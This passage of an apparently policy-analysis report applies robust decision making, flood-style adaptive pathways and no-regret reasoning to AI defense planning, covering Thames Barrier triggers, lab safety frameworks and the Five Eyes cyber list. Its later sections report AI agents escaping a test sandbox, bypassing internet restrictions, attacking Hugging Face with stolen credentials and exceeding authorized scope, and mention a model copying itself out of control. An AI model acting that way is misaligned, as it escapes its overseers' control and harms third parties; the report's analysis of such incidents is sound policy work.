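Governments' formal rules tend to require less than a full application of any of these methods. In the Netherlands, analysts who appraise large national infrastructure projects are expected to use both a high-growth and a low-growth scenario. Dutch flood planners, like those responsible for the Thames, also write conditions for later action into their plans. The UK Treasury's guidance on public spending describes real options analysis but does not require it for every project. In California, the Delta Stewardship Council (2024) reports that the state's water department already uses parts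 of these methods, and that planners can learn a lot without applying all of them. That is helpful for agencies with little money, although using "parts" of a method could mean anything from running thousands of simulations to holding a meeting about droughts.

### The debate over terrorism insurance

RDM also played a part in a counterterrorism decision. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which committed the federal government to compensating insurers for losses from very large attacks. In return, insurers had to offer coverage against attacks of all sizes. When Congress debated renewing the program in 2007, one of the main questions was whether it would cost taxpayers money.

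The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the federal terrorism insurance program would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover from 0 to 100 percent, along with 16 other uncertain inputs, and ran thousands of combinations. Lempert and colleagues explain that the result depended mainly on this share and on the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses. The program saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of assumptions about both.

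A hypothetical example shows why assuming zero compensation matters. Suppose an attack causes 60 in damage. With the program, 20 of that is uninsured and the government pays insurers 2. Without the program, 40 is uninsured. If Congress compensates a share *c* of uninsured losses, taxpayers pay 2 + 20*c* with the program and 40*c* without it. Ending the program appears to cost taxpayers nothing if *c* is assumed to be zero, but keeping it costs them less whenever *c* is above 0.1.

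Congress renewed the program. RAND's researchers say their analysis contributed significantly to the debate. This is plausible, but insurers and property owners also had good reasons to want renewal, so the case is weaker evidence of influence than the Inland Empire plan. It is still a useful example for AI defense, because legislators could compare the options without agreeing on what a future Congress would do.

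### The munitions mix study

RAND's study of the mix of weapons carried by US aircraft more closely resembles the choice between broad and tailored defenses. A stockpile that suits one war may not suit the next, and some weapons cost far more than others. The US defense think tank CSBA (2023) gives approximate prices of $34,000 for a JDAM guided bomb and $1,248,000, about 37 times as much, for a JASSM, a missile that aircraft can launch from much farther away.

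For decades, researchers had criticized the usual way of planning these stockpiles. Kassing, Crawford and colleagues (1991) recommended in *Estimating Conventional Munitions Requirements* that planners deal with uncertainties they were largely ignoring. Loeb (2005) found that the process for buying guided munitions still predicted demand from a few specific scenarios. It also didn't treat cost as an integral factor, so planners couldn't easily see what they gave up by choosing one mix of munitions over another.

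In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) tried RDM on the problem. They built a fast model that assigned weapons to targets and put it inside a program that generated many thousands of possible futures, each a 20-year series of military campaigns. They tested a wide range of strategies and then analyzed some that might be more robust. They examined one strategy, "Big+Deter-Mixed," in both a moderate and an extreme scenario.

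Lempert and colleagues found a strategy for stockpiling weapons that performed well across many futures. Its robustness depended on the rules for replacing weapons after each campaign as well as on the planned mix of weapons. Planners who consider only a single war can easily miss the importance of the replacement rules, because they set a target for the stockpile without testing what happens after the military has used part of it.

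An invented example using the CSBA prices shows how much a replacement rule can matter. Suppose an air force has 100 missiles and 1,000 guided bombs, uses half of each in a campaign, and has $40 million to spend before the next one. If it replaces the bombs first, it will have 1,000 bombs and 68 missiles, which is the better stockpile for a long campaign against a weak enemy. If it replaces the missiles first, it will have about 500 bombs and 82 missiles, which is better against strong air defenses.

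An agency defending against AI-enabled threats needs a similar rule. After a major cyberattack, it will be under pressure to spend its whole emergency budget on cyber defenses. Giving in to such pressure a few times could leave it badly prepared for a pathogen, even if it began with a sensible mix of broad and tailored defenses. Simulating a series of attacks would show this danger, which the single-attack examples used so far do not.

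The munitions study was a commissioned proof of concept, so it is not evidence that the Department of Defense bought different weapons. The study also suggested how the department could fit RDM into its planning process.

*On Robustness in Nonconvex Optimization with Application to Defense Planning* (2022) includes a model for assigning ships and missiles to missions, with penalties for having too few missiles or using a less suitable type. When the number of missiles each mission needs is uncertain, the worst case is always that it needs more, so the planner can simply solve the ordinary problem with higher requirements. This shortcut works because only underestimating the requirements is harmful. It would not settle a choice between cyber and pathogen defenses, where overestimating either threat can also be harmful.

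### Why defense planners have been slow to adopt them

Defense planners already consider several futures. *Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning* (2009), which discusses Australia's armed forces, describes scenarios as most defense organizations' preferred tool. But planners who choose a few scenarios in advance can end up treating them as forecasts. In a monograph on scenario planning in the Pentagon, Fitzsimmons argues that uncertainty and complexity combine with the department's bureaucracy to undermine such planning.

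RAND has long promoted alternatives. In *Setting Global Defense Strategy in the Face of Uncertainty*, Gompert, Davis and colleagues (2008) demonstrated a way to compare the effectiveness, risks and costs of US defense strategies when officials have different strategic perspectives. Davis (2012), reviewing two decades of RAND's work for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, recommended that policymakers require their organizations to analyze uncertainty in this way. He called this vision "somewhat radical," which suggests it was far from normal practice.

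RDM was still not normal practice in the Air Force seven years later. In *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (2019), published three years after RAND's munitions study, Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues concluded that RDM suited the service's decisions about future weapons and technology. They recommended that the Air Force start by testing it on one investment problem.

One obstacle is that officials often want a single number. RDM mainly produces curves showing what each plan gains and gives up, but a budget request needs one amount for each program. Davis describes a common compromise in which analysts list their assumptions, wait for the policymaker to acknowledge them, and then present a best estimate. He considers this inadequate even if the assumptions are reasonable, because the policymaker still doesn't learn how to hedge in case they are wrong.

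Davis also argues that hedging is worth more than the last improvements to a plan for the expected case. In the running example, if the probability of a cyberattack is 0.7, the cyber-tailored plan's expected loss is only 0.6 lower than the mixed plan's. If the probability is 0.5, the cyber-tailored plan's expected loss is 7 higher. An official who sees only the estimates for 0.7 would have no reason to choose the mixed plan.

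Annual budgets cause a different problem. If the agency pays 3 a year to keep a cyber countermeasure ready and the legislature cuts the program after two years, the agency has spent 6 and no longer has the option. Defenses that nobody sees are especially easy to cut. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* notes that ships and aircraft are visible for decades, while munitions sit in bunkers until a war starts or they expire, so the military services have often cut munitions to pay for other priorities. Offline backups and trained crisis staff could easily be cut for the same reason.

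Secrecy makes the analysis harder to do well. RDM works best when people who disagree can examine the assumptions together, as officials and local participants did in the Inland Empire workshops. In defense, some of those people may lack security clearances. Leftwich and colleagues recommend managing classification so that a test includes important developments without excluding too many analysts and decision-makers. In AI defense, a list of futures in which a plan fails could also help attackers. An agency might publish its method and broad conclusions but keep the detailed results secret.

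Models are also expensive to build. At a workshop on RDM, Air Force officials and RAND experts worried that suitable models might not exist and that the service might not have enough staff. Leftwich and colleagues suggest starting with a mostly qualitative study, which they think could take 8 to 12 months. An AI defense agency could do the same by comparing a few plans across a wide range of futures, but it would probably miss failures caused by unusual combinations of conditions, like the one that made the Inland Empire plan fail.

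### Foresight and AI defense

Some governments have permanent offices that study possible futures. Singapore has a Centre for Strategic Futures in the Prime Minister's Office, and Dutch planning bureaus publish long-term scenarios. In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science described five futures for AI in 2030, from one with unpredictable and highly capable systems to one in which AI disappoints. Such work can add futures to an RDM study that an agency would otherwise miss. But the agency can't use it to decide which defenses to buy unless someone also estimates how each one would perform in those futures. The RAND crisis exercises described earlier have a similar limitation.

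Governments, too, appear to have published no RDM studies of AI defense. It is harder to say whether any government has used minimax regret or info-gap analysis, since an agency could apply either rule in an internal memo or a classified study. The info-gap model of defense spending by Ben-Gad and colleagues is academic work, so it doesn't show that a government has used the method.

### When robustness justifies a choice already made

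Officials can also use the word "robust" to lend respectability to a plan they already wanted. In the running example, maximin supports the broad plan, while info-gap analysis can support the mixed or the cyber-tailored plan, depending on the required loss. An official could therefore find a robust method to support any of the three. Officials can further influence the result by choosing which futures and rival plans to include.

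Ordinary forecasts offer the same opportunity, as the assumption about compensation in the terrorism insurance debate shows. The remedy in both cases is to make the important choices before anyone sees the results. For example, an agency could announce its decision rule and its limit on acceptable losses, and let critics of its preferred plan add some of the futures it tests. It should also report how the rejected plans performed, so that outsiders can check whether a small change in the rule would have reversed the decision.

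Supporters of these methods think they can improve public debate as well as individual plans. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that presenting policy advice as predictions can undermine trust and make good decisions harder. He recommends using several models, continuing to learn, and developing robust solutions with the people affected. He believes this could repair the relationship between experts, officials and the public. His chapter *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) similarly describes the aim of RDM as better decisions, not better predictions.

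The Inland Empire case gives this view some support, since RAND reports that even local people who doubted climate change came to support the final plan. However, the agency also held workshops where these people discussed the plan. Without a similar agency that held workshops but used an ordinary forecast, it is hard to tell how much of the agreement came from the simulations.

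## Plans with triggers: from flood defense to AI safety frameworks

In the simulations of the Inland Empire water plan, most of the improvement came from checking supplies every five years and adjusting the plan. Managers can do this only if they know what to check, which reading should make them act, and how early they must do so. Planners who use adaptive pathways work these things out in advance for a whole sequence of measures.

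### How planners build a pathway

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines two older methods, one for mapping sequences of measures and one for monitoring a plan. Planners first define success in measurable terms. In the paper's example, a simplified study of Dutch lakes and rivers, success meant no floods for 100 years and a freshwater shortage no more than about once a decade.

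The planners then look for the condition at which each measure would stop being enough, called its *adaptation tipping point*. For example, a sea wall might be high enough until the sea has risen by half a meter. Planners estimate when that will happen by simulating many futures, since the date depends on how fast the sea rises. A rough estimate is enough, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

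Next, planners map the measures that could follow each tipping point. The result looks like a subway map, with measures as lines and tipping points as stations where planners have to switch measures. In one illustration, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and four measures could replace it. Measures A and D would work for a century in every future considered. B would last only about five years. C would last a century in all but one future, where planners would have to switch again.

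A short-lived measure can be worth taking if it costs little and leaves other options open. But some measures rule out others. The Dutch could raise the level of the IJsselmeer, a large lake, so that it drains into the rising sea by gravity and stores water for droughts. If they instead install large pumps and keep the lake at its present level, they can no longer use a higher lake as a reservoir.

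Finally, planners choose signposts and triggers. A *signpost* is an indicator they watch, and a *trigger* is the value of that indicator at which they take a planned step. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, distinguish signposts that track causes, such as sea level, from signposts that track results, such as flood damage. Causes often give an earlier and clearer signal, but officials may find results more convincing because results relate directly to their responsibilities.

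The timing of a trigger depends on *lead time*, the time between deciding on a defense and having it work. Planners also need time to notice the signal and make the decision, so the rule is

trigger date ≤ failure date − (time to detect + time to decide + time to build)

If officials wait until the old measure fails, people will be unprotected until the new one is ready. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore distinguish weak signals, which suggest that a tipping point may be approaching, from strong signals, which indicate that one is likely. A weak signal is enough to justify studies and preparation.

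### What reviews changed in London and the Netherlands

The Thames Barrier is a row of gates that closes to keep storm tides out of central London. Its designers relied on climate assumptions from the early 1970s. Germany's development agency, GIZ (2024), reports an estimate that any major change to the Thames defenses would take 20 to 30 years. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, and its partners published an adaptive plan for the estuary in 2012. Every five years, Environment Agency staff check whether the estuary is changing as expected, and they revise the whole plan every ten.

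The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) lists ten signposts, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defenses and the number of barrier closures. The required defense heights stay fixed, and only the deadlines for reaching them change.

For example, the agency closes the barrier when it expects a tide to spill over the walls upstream. Too many closures leave too little time for maintenance, so it has set a limit of 50 a year on average. With higher walls, the agency could leave the barrier open for higher tides and close it less often, but the walls take years to raise. The agency therefore projects when the average will reach 50 and uses that date to set the deadline for raising them. Brand and Haigh describe a newer tool for this projection, which simulates storm surges and tidal cycles to give a range for the number of closures instead of a single estimate.

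The first full review, which the agency completed in 2023, changed several deadlines.

| Step | 2012 plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defenses downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defenses upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgrade or replacement working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defenses again | 2100 | 2090 |

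The sea at the mouth of the estuary rose by 3.6 millimeters a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with an average of 1.4 millimeters a year since 1911. According to *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), the original plan had anticipated about this much, so the 2070 deadline for the barrier did not need to change. But the barrier was closing more often, which suggested that the upstream walls would need raising sooner.

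The Environment Agency moved the barrier decision to an earlier date for a different reason. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the earlier date leaves enough time for planning and approval. The plan now allows 30 years between the decision and a working barrier, instead of 20. The agency also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream defenses from 5 years to between 10 and 15. An organization that monitors only the threat would miss changes like these, because the threat was developing as expected but the estimated lead time was too short.

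The review also found that the main options had become much closer in costs and benefits, so the agency kept all of them open. Planners therefore need rights to the land for every option until they choose one, in an area where demand for land is very high, as the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains. The deadlines may move again, since the agency published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review in August 2026.

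The Thames plan is good evidence that an organization can monitor its signposts for more than a decade and change its deadlines in response. It is not yet evidence that the organization will build on time, because the most expensive decisions are still ahead. There is also no way to observe how London would have fared under a fixed plan.

The Dutch Delta Programme plans the country's flood protection and freshwater supply. Its scenarios assumed that the sea would rise by 35 to 85 centimeters by 2100, but later evidence suggested that it might rise faster and further. Haasnoot and colleagues report that this led to more research but, at least by 2018, no earlier construction. In their simplified study, the existing arrangements around the IJsselmeer would be enough for about 30 years, and modest improvements would add another ten. More research is a sensible response to a weak signal if it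 will be finished before the last date for a decision, but otherwise it can become a way to put the decision off.

### A pathway for AI defense

A defense agency could start with broad hardening through faster patching, offline backups and trained crisis staff. It could also fund the design of one tailored countermeasure, such as a system that finds and isolates AI agents inside the networks that control the power grid. The agency would build it only if a signpost reached its trigger.

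Suppose the signpost is the length of the cyber tasks that the best AI systems can complete, with today's level set at 100, and tests with simulated attacks show that broad hardening stops being enough at 3,200. If task length doubles every four months, slightly faster than the estimates described earlier, the agency has five doublings, or 20 months, before that point.

If the countermeasure takes a year to build, capability will double three times during construction. The agency therefore has to start by the time the signpost reaches 3,200 / 2³, or 400. In general,

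trigger level = failure level / 2^(*L*/*D*)

where *L* is the total lead time and *D* is the doubling time. Acting three doublings ahead means committing the money when AI systems have only an eighth of the capability that the agency is worried about. This could be hard to justify to a legislature, since the defenses would still be working well.

Even that leaves no time to detect the signal or make the decision. If evaluators need two months to test new systems and officials need two more to approve the spending, *L* is 16 months and the trigger falls to 200. Broad hardening will be enough for another 20 months, but the agency must act within four.

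The doubling time could also be wrong. The table shows what the trigger should have been in each case and what happens if the agency uses 200.

| Actual doubling time | Correct trigger | Result of using 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 79, which capability has already passed | Countermeasure is 4 months late |
| 4 months | 200 | Countermeasure is just in time |
| 8 months | 800 | Countermeasure is 16 months early |

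The agency can reduce this risk by shortening the lead time. If it signs contracts and gets approval in advance, it might need two months to detect the signal, none to decide and six to build. It could then wait until the signpost reached 800. If the signpost doubled every three months, the countermeasure would be two months late instead of four.

The pathway also needs branches. If tests show that AI systems are becoming useful for making pathogens before the cyber trigger is reached, the agency might reserve vaccine production first. The agency should also track an outcome, such as the number of days hospitals lose to cyberattacks. If that number rises while capability is still below its trigger, broad hardening is probably weaker than expected and the agency should reassess the plan.

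The countermeasure will have a tipping point of its own. If it works against systems up to eight times as capable as those that defeat broad hardening, it will be enough for only one more year. If its replacement also takes 16 months from signal to completion, the agency would have to start on it four months before the first countermeasure was ready. An AI defense agency may therefore be unable to finish one measure before committing to the next, as flood planners usually can.

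For the same reason, an AI plan can't copy the Thames plan's review schedule. If capability doubles every four months, it doubles 15 times in five years, growing by a factor of about 33,000. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends that public bodies using AI review their rules on a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months. At that rate of doubling, capability could almost triple between six-monthly reviews, so major new models should also trigger a review.

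### AI developers' safety frameworks

Some AI companies already have plans with triggers. They test their models for dangerous capabilities and promise stricter safeguards if a model reaches a stated level. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels as adaptive triggers. Unlike flood planners, who can only respond to changes in the sea, an AI company can also slow the development of a dangerous capability by pausing training.

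Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause AI development in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. The new policy relies instead on safety roadmaps and published risk reports.

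One reasonable argument for this change is that a pause by one company does little good if a competitor soon releases an equally dangerous model. But in a close race no company has a significant lead, so a rule like this would never make any of them pause. Anthropic has still stopped some work voluntarily. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

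OpenAI's levels for cyber capability had more visible effects in 2026. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, which the model's system card describes as a precaution. It was the company's first launch at that level. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical. It paused internal work on Astra where that work did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

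On September 1, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model. Axios reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. The designation therefore limited what most users could do with the model but did not keep it off the market.

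OpenAI first treated a model as High about seven months before it named one Critical. An agency that responded to the High designation by starting a defense that takes a year to build would still have had about five months of work left when the Critical designation came. These designations are useful public signals, but companies announce them close to a model's release, which is late to start building a defense. An agency would do better to set its main trigger on earlier test results and treat a company's designation as confirmation.

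OpenAI also paused work after things had gone wrong. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. In September, an agent got around restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

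As expected of signposts that track results, these incidents were convincing enough to stop valuable work, but in the Hugging Face case the harm had already happened. Testing worked better later that month. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

### Coordinating responses beyond one company

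A company's framework covers only what that company will do with its own models, so it doesn't help a hospital, a cloud provider or a rival developer decide what to do when a trigger is reached. Mengesha calls this the coordination gap. He also criticizes the frameworks for treating each type of danger separately. They don't set out a clear response to a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory, or to a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then does nothing obviously dangerous. In a crisis, the organizations involved might be discussing such cases with each other for the first time.

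Mengesha says the companies' policies firmly commit them to halt or withhold deployment without required safeguards. Anthropic's policy no longer includes a firm commitment to halt, but this change supports his main argument. If a company's decision to pause depends on its competitors, other organizations need to know more about how it would decide.

He supports the argument with experiments on climate cooperation, in which people contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When participants don't know the threshold for catastrophe, contributions collapse, even among those who would prefer to cooperate. AI companies that disagree about which capabilities are dangerous may behave similarly, though a company with billions of dollars at stake is very different from a participant in an experiment.

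Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would choose a set of crisis scenarios, and a public authority would maintain them. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as a power company's emergency plan that depends on a cloud service the provider intends to shut down in the same emergency.

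Organizations with good plans could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. They might also put up money they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was reached. Mengesha thinks a worldwide registry is unrealistic for now because governments and companies have reasons to hide what they know. A national registry could start with a few scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises.

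The registry remains a proposal, and Mengesha lists several ways it could fail. The panel could choose scenarios that are too narrow to be useful or too broad to prepare for. Participants could mistake a filed plan for real preparation, or file impressive plans they have neither the ability nor the intention to carry out. Companies or officials could influence the choice of scenarios to serve their own interests. Financial penalties would discourage empty promises, but someone would have to decide whether a trigger had been reached, which could be very hard in the ambiguous cases he most wants to cover.

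### False alarms, late signals and moved thresholds

An agency setting a trigger has to weigh the money wasted if it is too low against the risk to people if it is too high. In the running example, suppose finishing the cyber countermeasure costs 5 and reduces the loss from a cyberattack from 40 to 15. If *P* is the probability that the attack is coming once the signal appears, the expected loss is 5 + 15*P* if the agency finishes the countermeasure and 40*P* if it does nothing. The agency should therefore finish it whenever *P* is above 0.2, which means accepting almost four false alarms for every real one.

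Mengesha warns that repeated false alarms also damage credibility and lead to pressure to relax the standards. A legislature that has paid for three unnecessary countermeasures may refuse to pay for a fourth. An agency can limit this problem by taking only cheap steps, such as updating designs, in response to weak signals and requiring a stronger signal before construction.

Late signals often come from poor signposts. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (2019) proposes judging signposts by their relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. In AI defense, these criteria can conflict. Attackers' intentions are highly relevant but hard to observe. A model's exam score is easier to observe, but it may be a poor guide to real attacks. Watching everything would make the system more complete, but officials might then miss the important signals.

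Haasnoot and colleagues add that a signal should be convincing and connected to an institution that can act on it. Even an excellent test is of little use if the people who see its results have no authority to spend money.

Even a relevant signpost can be badly measured. As described earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute found that its limit on computing had reduced its estimate of the leading models' capability from about 14 hours to 2 hours. That is a difference of about 2.8 doublings, so at four months per doubling, an agency relying on the lower figure would have acted about 11 months late, almost the whole time needed to build the countermeasure.

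*Graphical Instruments for a timely adaptation to Climate Change* recommends that, before adopting a plan, planners test whether they could adapt on time. An AI defense agency could do this by simulating many rates of progress, adding realistic measurement errors and delays, and counting how often the countermeasure would be late. If it was late too often, the agency could lower the trigger or prepare more in advance.

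People can also move a threshold because acting on it has become inconvenient. Mengesha notes that companies resist precise triggers because these limit managers' freedom to respond to competition. Anthropic's revision is a related case, since it weakened the promised response to inadequate safeguards at a time of intense competition.

A threshold can change without being weakened. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* includes an early chart of options for the Thames with a marker for 70 barrier closures a year, while the limit is now 50. Under the Thames plan's rules for changes, the agency reviews the evidence on a fixed schedule, publishes its findings and moves the deadlines but not the required heights. An AI company could similarly commit to changing its thresholds only at scheduled reviews, with published reasons and an outside evaluator's opinion.

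Xavier suggests making some responses automatic. If a public body saw certain capabilities or patterns of misuse, it would have to restrict access to an AI system, order an independent review or suspend its use. He has not tested the idea, and an automatic response to a false alarm could be expensive. Automatic responses make most sense for steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as restricting access for a week. For a countermeasure that costs billions, officials will probably insist on making the decision themselves, so the agency should count their decision time as part of the lead time.

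## No-regret and low-regret measures in AI defense

An agency doesn't need a trigger for a measure that is worth buying now whatever its signposts later show. People often describe patching, backups and crisis training this way, but this is a strong claim, and it doesn't hold for some of the measures governments now recommend.

### The two tests

A *no-regret measure* has benefits that exceed its costs in every future considered, including those without any AI-enabled attack. A *low-regret measure* costs little if the threat never comes and provides large benefits if it does.

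The terms come from climate policy. Governments that disagreed about global warming could still agree to insulate buildings, because lower fuel bills would repay the cost. In its 1995 assessment, the UN climate panel called a measure no-regret if benefits such as cheaper energy and cleaner air at least equaled its cost to society, leaving aside the benefits of slowing climate change. By the same test, an AI defense is no-regret if its benefits against ordinary crime, accidents and equipment failure at least equal its cost.

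The standard objection is that money always has another use. Suppose offline backups for a group of hospitals cost 4. They prevent losses of 5 from ordinary ransomware and failed disks in a quiet future, and 20 in a large AI-enabled cyberattack. Extra staff to install patches also cost 4, and prevent losses of 9 in the quiet future and 15 in the attack. Both measures pass the strict test. But an agency with only 4 to spend will regret choosing backups if the future is quiet, and will regret choosing patching staff if the attack comes. Passing the test shows only that a measure is better than doing nothing. Under the minimax regret rule, a plan has zero regret only if it is the best available in every future, and no plan in the running example is.

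The low-regret test is easier to pass but vaguer. Suppose rehearsing how to run an emergency phone line on paper costs 0.5, saves nothing in the quiet future and saves 10 in the attack. It fails the strict test, but its average savings exceed its cost if the probability of the attack is above 5 percent. Using the words "little" and "much" therefore involves an implicit judgment about probability, though not a very demanding one. Small costs also add up. Twenty such measures would cost 10, and they wouldn't each save 10 in the same attack.

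### The Five Eyes list

In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) jointly warn business leaders that AI will transform cyberattacks within months. They recommend five actions, which they describe as not new but now urgent. They do not give the costs of these actions.

| Action | Benefit without AI-enabled attacks | Main cost |
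|---|---|---|
| Limit access and connections | Fewer ways in for ordinary criminals | Slower work for staff and suppliers |
| Patch faster | Fewer flaws that any attacker could use | Staff time; outages from faulty patches |
| Replace old systems | Fewer breakdowns and cheaper upkeep | Large initial expense and disruption |
| Strengthen identity checks | Less fraud with stolen passwords | Equipment and time lost logging in |
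| Prepare for incidents | Faster recovery from fires, floods and software faults | Staff time for plans and exercises |

The organization that owns the system pays for nearly all of this. Identity checks and access limits probably pass the strict test in most organizations, because criminals steal passwords all the time. Incident preparation is cheap enough to be at least low-regret, and it is the only item on the list that would help much in a pandemic. Replacing old systems is harder to justify unless they are near the end of their useful lives.

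Faster patching can do harm even if nobody attacks, although it looks like the safest choice. In November 2026 a series of outages blocked email, delayed banking and grounded aircraft for hours (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026). The causes were still unclear, but experts and US officials thought hurried patching was probably a major factor (The Business Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026). Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. One security executive said companies often install emergency patches without full testing.

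The evidence for this explanation is mixed. PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* describes the incidents as unrelated, and reports that the flight disruption followed a router replacement and that the Microsoft outage came from a bug introduced in July. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the research chief of Downdetector, which collects outage reports, saw some coincidence and a downward trend in outages. But Head Topics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott* reports that the US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed patching for an outage at the National Security Agency. If he is right, faster patching has already caused losses without an attack.

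An organization can reduce this risk by choosing which patches to rush. Suppose a breach would do a hospital 100 units of harm, an outage would do 5, and skipping a week of testing raises the chance of an outage by 2 percentage points. Skipping the tests then adds 0.1 units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of attackers using the flaw against the hospital that week is above 0.1 percent. The chance could easily be higher than that for a flaw attackers are already using elsewhere, but not for most flaws. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 and knew of attacks using 1,363 of them, or about 1.4 percent.

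Waiting for evidence of attacks is also becoming riskier. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg et al., 2026) reports that the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw after its disclosure fell from about two months in 2018–19 to five days by 2023. Attackers now sometimes exploit a flaw before anyone discloses it.

### Estonia's doctrine and Carnegie's agenda

*National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* sets out a doctrine that draws on Estonia's experience since a national-scale cyberattack in 2007. Raieste and colleagues, a group that includes senior officials, bankers, an academic and employees of the technology company Nortal, offer it as a contribution to debate, so it doesn't commit Estonia to spending anything.

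They propose six policies:

- Name the functions that must not fail, and rehearse a fallback for each.
- Strengthen the services that establish digital trust, such as identity systems, signatures and official registers.
- Enforce minimum security standards.
- Give defenders legal authority in advance, so that they can act within hours.
- Plan cyber defense as a single national workforce, including reservists and ordinary citizens.
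- Tell the public about incidents quickly.

Most of these measures would help whatever caused the disruption. In 2017 Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards because of a flaw in their chips. Raieste and colleagues explain that the country kept functioning because people had a second way to prove who they were. This backup was useful even without an AI-enabled attack, although Estonia had to maintain two systems where one would usually be enough.

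Legal authority to act quickly is less clearly a no-regret measure, because automated defenses can make mistakes. Raieste and colleagues acknowledge that a false alarm could cut off a hospital or freeze payments. They would let AI contain minor incidents under rules set in advance, which limits the damage from false alarms but doesn't eliminate it.

The state would pay for much of the trust infrastructure and the workforce. Regulated companies would have to meet the standards and undergo independent audits, and suppliers would face tougher terms in government contracts. The recommendations for audits and fallbacks don't include prices, so nobody can apply the strict test to them yet.

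The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, published the agenda *Load-Bearing* on December 3, 2026. In it, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) worry about a different source of harm, the AI that companies are building into power grids, transportation and communications. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and say those utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They also expect AI to replace workers, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails.

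Their agenda would be useful against both accidents and attacks in any future where infrastructure depends on AI, but worth less if utilities tried AI and gave it up. The recommendations are for federal and state governments, businesses and other organizations. According to OpenMined, 80 percent of US critical infrastructure owners and operators are private companies, so much of the cost would probably fall on them and their customers.

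Pendleton and colleagues argue for acting now because changes will become much more expensive once AI is part of these systems. Suppose a manual fallback costs 1 to include during installation and 5 to add later. Including it now is cheaper on average if the chance of needing it is above 20 percent, even before counting the harm from being without it. The fallback is a low-regret measure because the money is wasted if nobody needs it.

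### Ordinary and new failures in the Hugging Face breach

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of AI-enabled attacks that ordinary security measures stopped, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is one of the best documented.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) describes the intrusion at Hugging Face as the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. During a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model acting without human direction escaped from its isolated environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw and used stolen credentials to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the intruder then collected more credentials and moved through several internal groups of computers over a weekend.

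GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, argues that the weaknesses in the Hugging Face breach were the same as in many earlier ones. GitGuardian has an interest in that conclusion, but Hugging Face's own account supports it. Tighter limits on what each credential could do might have confined the intruder to fewer systems. Hugging Face also improved its alerts afterward so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend response had been too slow. Faster patching would probably have helped less, because nobody can install a patch for a flaw that the software's developers don't know about.

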